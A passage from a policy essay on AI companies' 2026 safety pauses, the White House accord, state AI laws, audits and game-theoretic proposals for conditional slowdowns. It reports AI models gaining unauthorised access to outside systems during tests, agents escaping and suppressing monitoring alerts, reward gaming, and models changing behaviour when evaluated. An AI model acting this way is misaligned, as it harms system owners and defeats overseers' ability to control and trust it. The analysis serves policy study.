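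OpenAI also promised in August to revise its framework. It had meant to do this before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical first. OpenAI still used the old framework to classify Astra in September and does not appear to have published a new one by early December.

### Whether Anthropic slowed down too

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. When OpenAI announced a pause four days later, the companies seemed to have swapped roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public.

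The difference was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had been slowing some of its work while maintaining that its best models did not need a pause. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

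Anthropic also described earlier slowdowns. In February it threw away three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month so that staff could repair them, and found problems in more than a tenth. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

| When | Company | What it held back | Apparent reason |
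|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Three days of training, which it discarded | A model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were outpacing the staff who checked them |
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | The incident and weak monitoring |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its own incidents |
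| August | OpenAI | Some work on Astra, and its largest training run until 28 August | Astra's hacking ability and doubts about safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | Safety concerns |

These dates are little evidence that one company slowed down because the other had. Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it almost certainly began before OpenAI announced its own on August 18. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to publish what it had done, but the incidents are a simpler explanation for the pause itself. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Meta, Google and xAI do not appear to have announced pauses in response to OpenAI's.

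Rivals deciding how much caution to expect from Anthropic that spring could all see that version 3.0 of its policy no longer included its promise to pause, but they probably knew little about the extra care it had taken by slowing down in February and April.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from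 the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

If METR is right, Anthropic may not have needed a longer pause in August, but more because its models had limited ability than because of its safeguards. That protection is temporary, because the company keeps trying to make its models more capable.

The October review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had better terms for its November review of the risks from automated research. It saw extensive private data and could tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has therefore grown since the company dropped its promise to pause, but it still depends on what Anthropic agrees to share.

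### What the government added

The US government was meanwhile building its own voluntary checks. An executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to create a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Companies could submit a model up to 30 days in advance, but the order ruled out compulsory licensing. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials discussed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. In September, advocacy groups wrote to President Trump asking him to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

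Secrecy makes the framework less useful as a shared norm. The companies at the meeting knew roughly what the government wanted, but outsiders could hardly criticise a company for avoiding a review whose terms they had never seen.

Companies also had reason to doubt how voluntary the system was. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials were worried about its capabilities. The bird flu researchers of 2012 had paused partly because they feared the kind of government intervention that the AI companies had already experienced. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official said the company had informed the administration "voluntarily", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

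On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so it does not slow the race under the economic model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

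The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, much as models did in July. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

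These commitments are easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is independent or has seen enough to find a problem.

The Accord also largely fails to provide what "Pacing the Frontier" requested in July, an international way to slow AI development. Instead, it makes six American companies monitor their models more closely. That could still help, because nobody can verify a slowdown without some access to what companies are doing.

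### Why the companies slowed down

One reading of these events is that the norm recovered. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, which is better evidence for a norm than statements of support. It also acted on its own definition of a dangerous ability while its main rival was denying that it needed a pause. Anthropic's restraint in February and April suggests that it still valued caution when it weakened its promise.

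But the norm has not fully recovered. That would require disapproval of companies that don't comply, and there is little sign that companies penalised or even criticised rivals for failing to pause. Anthropic has not restored its general promise, and the other companies' pledges seem as weak as they were in July. Companies have shown more restraint since the promises weakened, but their rivals have less reason to expect it to continue.

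The security incidents explain the August slowdowns better. Both companies paused soon after their own models broke into other people's systems, and both resumed most of the work once they improved isolation and monitoring. Altman said the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its concern about Astra does seem to have been partly separate, but the incident made that concern much harder to ignore.

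Even if alarm explains the slowdowns, the norm could still recover. In 1963, a temporary fear led governments to agree to a lasting rule, the partial test ban. The AI companies' alarm has so far led mainly to better security and a voluntary agreement on audits. If they slowed down only because they were alarmed, they may be less willing to do so again once the new controls make another incident seem unlikely.

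The companies' own interests also mattered. Four senior people who had worked on safety, ethics or related questions had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Slowing down voluntarily may also have seemed better than waiting for the government to restrict another model.

Support for an industry-wide slowdown is especially easy to attribute to self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help it stay ahead. A wish to stay ahead cannot explain why Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were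 behind, also responded favourably, but they gave up very little by approving of a proposal.

Anthropic disclosed its own slowdowns on 31 August, almost three months before its share sale, although a simple version of this theory also predicts that it would have hidden them until after the sale. In late November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic held back the training of its next model, even though a delay then could have alarmed its new shareholders. The delay would be stronger evidence of a recovering norm if test results had prompted it, rather than another incident or a problem that would have made the model hard to sell.

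Records of when and why the companies made these decisions would help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI's managers decided to slow Astra before they learned of the Hugging Face attack, the attack could not have been the original cause. Records of their discussions could also show whether they worried mainly about danger, staff departures or government restrictions. Auditors might see such records, but the published deadlines do not require companies to reveal them.

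Future conduct will be easier to observe. A company that slows down after a worrying test, with no recent incident and while losing ground to a rival, will have given something up for the sake of caution. Alarm is the better explanation if slowdowns occur only after public embarrassments, and self-interest is more likely if they occur mainly when a company is well ahead or officials are threatening to intervene.

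Rivals will find it easier to rely on OpenAI's conduct in August if its revised framework keeps the promise to halt a Critical model and lets outsiders judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If the framework replaces the halt with a general intention to pace OpenAI's work, others will have to guess whether the company would stop again.

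## Ways to make AI companies' safety norms survive a breach

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, but nothing obliges either to do so again, and their rivals can't count on it. Five measures might make such restraint more dependable: laws that enforce companies' own frameworks, outside audits, promises that take effect only when rivals join, clear terms for withdrawing a promise, and penalties from people the companies depend on.

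### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy and almost immediately violated it by releasing a coding model, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. No American law penalised the violation. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect a penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

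*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The EU's AI Act places duties directly on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

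| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

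Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in California's SB 53. The law requires companies to report a model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls only if this happens "outside of testing" (Regulatory Oversight, 2025), and the OpenAI models were being tested. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

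On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that OpenAI assured the public it was supervising its tests closely while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

### Whether such laws reward smaller promises

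OpenAI's response to the new laws somewhat supports the worry that companies will avoid fines by promising less. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework still covers "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic divides its promises similarly. If a court counts only the legal document as a company's framework, California can't fine that company under SB 53 for breaking the more ambitious one.

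OpenAI made the change three months after the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it also had an innocent reason to put its duties to two governments in one document. And it kept the older framework, which it used in August to restrict Astra.

The fines are probably too small to explain much. The maximum, $1 million, is a quarter of the lowest estimate for the cost of the computing power OpenAI needed to investigate the July incident. A company with a 10 per cent chance of one maximum fine would pay $100,000 on average. Companies have more to fear from court orders and bad publicity, and they can't escape those by moving a promise to a voluntary document, since Bonta's case rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances. If he wins, lawyers across the industry may advise their clients to say less about safety anywhere.

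Legislators could limit this effect by setting a minimum for what companies must promise. SB 53 specifies which subjects companies must cover, such as the security of unreleased models, but largely lets them decide how strict their precautions are. A stricter minimum would be difficult to pass. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 before it became law.

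Researchers could test the worry by scoring the legal and voluntary documents separately on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. If companies' legal documents scored lower than their earlier frameworks, while similar companies not covered by these laws kept their standards, the laws would be the likely cause.

### Outside audits and who pays for them

Companies can reciprocate a rival's restraint only if they can see it. An auditor can inspect things a company has good reason to keep private, such as its defences against theft, and report whether the company has kept its promises. Many companies don't promise even an internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on that measure.

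Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and those firms often reported illegal emissions as legal. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for randomly selected factories. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

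AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that a regulator would use to hire and assign auditors. But few people are qualified, and the companies they would inspect can hire them. *Trust but Verify* had an author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI.

AI is also harder to measure than smoke. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. An auditor could therefore certify a dangerous model in good faith.

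The objection is strong against audits of what a model would do, but weaker against audits of what a company has done. Computer logs and staff interviews can establish whether the company stopped a training run or let an unfinished model access the internet, regardless of how the model behaves in tests.

Somebody must also be able to act on the findings. Rost compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and rated the accountability of American medical device regulation as strong, partly because the regulator can recall a product. Rost rated the institutional design of AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six. These are one person's ratings on a scale Rost devised, but the difference in powers doesn't depend on them. An auditor who finds a problem under the Accord can't order a company to fix it.

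### Promises that take effect only when rivals sign

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree on a common pace of development (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked for a framework that the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. One way to build it is for each company to make a promise that takes effect only once enough rivals have made the same promise, so that no company risks slowing down alone.

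Suppose four AI companies are deciding whether to slow down. Each company that slows down loses 5 but makes all four safer, which is worth 2 to each of them. Slowing down therefore leaves a company 3 worse off, whatever the others do, so without an agreement none of them slows down. If all four did, each would gain 8 and lose 5, leaving it 3 better off.

The four companies could agree that the promise to slow down binds only if all of them sign, or that it binds the signatories once three have signed. They could also make a two-step agreement, in which three signatures would trigger 40 per cent of the slowdown and a fourth would trigger the rest. The table gives one company's payoff under each agreement if it signs and if it stays out.

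| Number of others that sign | All four must sign | Three must sign | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 or 0 | 3 or 6 | 3 or 2.4 |
| Two | 0 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.4 or 0 |
| One or none | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 |

If all four must sign, no company can lose by signing, but a single refusal blocks the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needs 44 specific countries to ratify it, has this weakness. If three signatures are enough, the agreement survives one refusal, but each company would prefer to be the one that refuses, because it would get 6 instead of 3.

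The two-step agreement avoids both problems. Three willing companies still gain a little if the fourth refuses, and the fourth does better by joining. In this example, the agreement works as long as the first step is less than half of the full slowdown. Real companies would have different costs and would argue about them. A company might also sign and then cheat, so the companies would need something like the audits described above.

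Competition law is a further obstacle, because governments usually punish rivals for agreeing to hold back their products. But the US Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Gan argues that safety standards and limits on the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting them would be harmless. Companies would be safer from lawsuits if legislators wrote the agreement into law, or at least authorised it in advance.

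### Why a pledge on speed fails in one model of the race

In November 2026 Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of how fast competing AI companies develop their technology. Three identical companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent and serving customers gets the rest. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

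A slower race gives safety research more time before the models become most dangerous. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys what they all have at stake. But a company that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. With a one-year lead over two rivals that are level with each other, it wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third of the time.

Gan adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe over the whole race. A company accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers that total by at least

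Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the loss from a month's delay due to impatience, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points. The first term is Nr rather than r because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

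If one rule set the same pace for every company, none could improve its chance of winning the prize by hurrying, and together they would take all the danger into account. They would then accept another month of delay even if it reduced the danger by only 0.25 points.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company chooses for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
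| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to follow the slower pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. A company choosing for itself accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 points of danger, and at the slower pace it removes far less. If one company kept the pledge anyway, its rivals would reduce their research share only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring.

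Gan expects the Accord's audits to reduce risk without slowing the race. If the audits led every company to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the companies would feel safer going faster and put the other 75 per cent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to about 54 per cent. If the companies also followed a common rule on pace, it would be about 4 per cent.

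Complete openness is the only thing besides a common rule that slows the race in the model. If every company immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The model assumes that the companies are in a dangerous race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of a head start so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the extra time produced no progress in safety research, even a common rule would not slow the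 companies down.

The model also assumes that each company chooses its pace only once, which matters more for norms. A company can't slow down because a rival did or retaliate against one that cheats, and the model therefore omits the responses that sustain restraint in repeated games. It is a good reason to distrust an unconditional pledge, but a pledge that binds every company once all have signed would work much like the common rule.

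In early December 2026, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill that comes close to such a rule. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for AI that improves itself, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A state agency would adjust the limits every quarter. Competitors outside the five could keep accelerating, so the bill would slow the race less than a rule that covered every company.

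### Terms for leaving a promise and returning to it

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the new policy applied at once. A notice period would have given staff, governments and rivals time to object or adjust. Notice can also remove much of the reward for abandoning a norm. In the repeated game between two laboratories, a laboratory that must give its rival enough notice to respond never gets the payoff of 5 for breaking the norm alone. Its monthly payoff drops from 3 to 1, so it loses by leaving even if it cares little about the future.

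A notice period can allow time for negotiation, but it can't stop a determined party from leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, and after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew in 2003, it claimed that it had already served all but one day of the notice.

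When a company publishes its reasons for changing a safety promise, others can judge whether it learned something or merely found the promise inconvenient. SB 53 requires companies to publish these reasons. But according to National Law Review, they have 30 days after a material change to publish the revised framework, so the explanation can come too late to influence the decision.

Expiry dates can help safety norms survive if they apply to exceptions rather than to the promises themselves. A promise that ends on a fixed day gives every company a reason to prepare for that day, and perhaps to break the promise early. When an exception expires, the original promise returns unless someone makes the case for renewing the exception. For example, a company that weakened its safeguards because of a careless rival could be required to restore them after six months, or as soon as the rival improved.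 The companies' existing competitor clauses include no such requirement.

Advance notice that a company will abandon a safeguard can start a rush. The United States hurried to test nuclear weapons before the 1958 testing pause, and a company might hurry too after learning of a rival's plans. This risk is smaller if all companies' promises stay in force during the notice period and auditors check compliance. If an emergency left no time for notice, a company could act at once, provided that the exception soon expired and an outsider reviewed the decision.

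### Who can make a breach expensive

A company's staff often learn of a breach first. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who manage AI risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Staff can also leave, which hurts a company more when their skills are rare.

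Customers and governments do not always punish a breach. Around the time Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, while the Defense Department stopped using its models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Customers apparently rewarded a refusal that made headlines and took little notice of the weaker safety policy, while the government penalised restraint. Investors may penalise restraint too, since the journalist Alex Heath expected them to react strongly to a pause like OpenAI's.

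State governments have put more pressure on OpenAI since the July attack. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena in August, and fifteen states jointly demanded information. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. Taking away those profits could deter companies more than a $1 million fine, because they would gain little from a breach. A court would first have to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from unsafe testing.

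Companies learn little about a norm from a penalty against a competitor if they think the competitor was unlucky rather than careless. OpenAI objected that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Four advocacy groups had already sued five companies at once in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

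Sanctions can also discourage openness. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so OpenAI's rivals may decide to investigate or publish less. Regulators could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report their own failures and increasing them for companies that conceal them. Protecting whistleblowers would also make concealment riskier.

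### The case against restoring these norms

Some critics think that promises to pause were a mistake and that nobody should repair them. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and others think it would only delay useful products. A modest slowdown may also achieve little. In Gan's model, a company that halves its research share finishes only about four months later, because computing power keeps growing. The extra time helps only if safety researchers use it well. If they can learn what they need only from more capable models, an early pause could waste much of that time.

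Supporters of open development object for a different reason. They fear that large companies will help write safety rules that only large companies can satisfy. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) similarly warned that the government's confidential system for reviewing models could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and "enable regulatory capture". Openness also lets outsiders find faults that a company missed or hid, and in Gan's model it removes the reason to race. But nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and a norm of holding back such models would be hard to combine with immediate publication.

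Axios reported that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to restrain themselves but thinks they should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Such a law would replace the informal norm with a legal one. But Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support one. Until it does, informal promises will govern much of what companies do with their most capable models.

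These objections apply more to some of the five remedies than to others. Someone who opposes every pause can still want companies to report incidents and keep the promises they make, and a developer that releases its models openly can also publish its safety tests. Limits on speed are harder to defend to these critics because the case for them depends on how dangerous the race is and how much safety research can achieve with more time.
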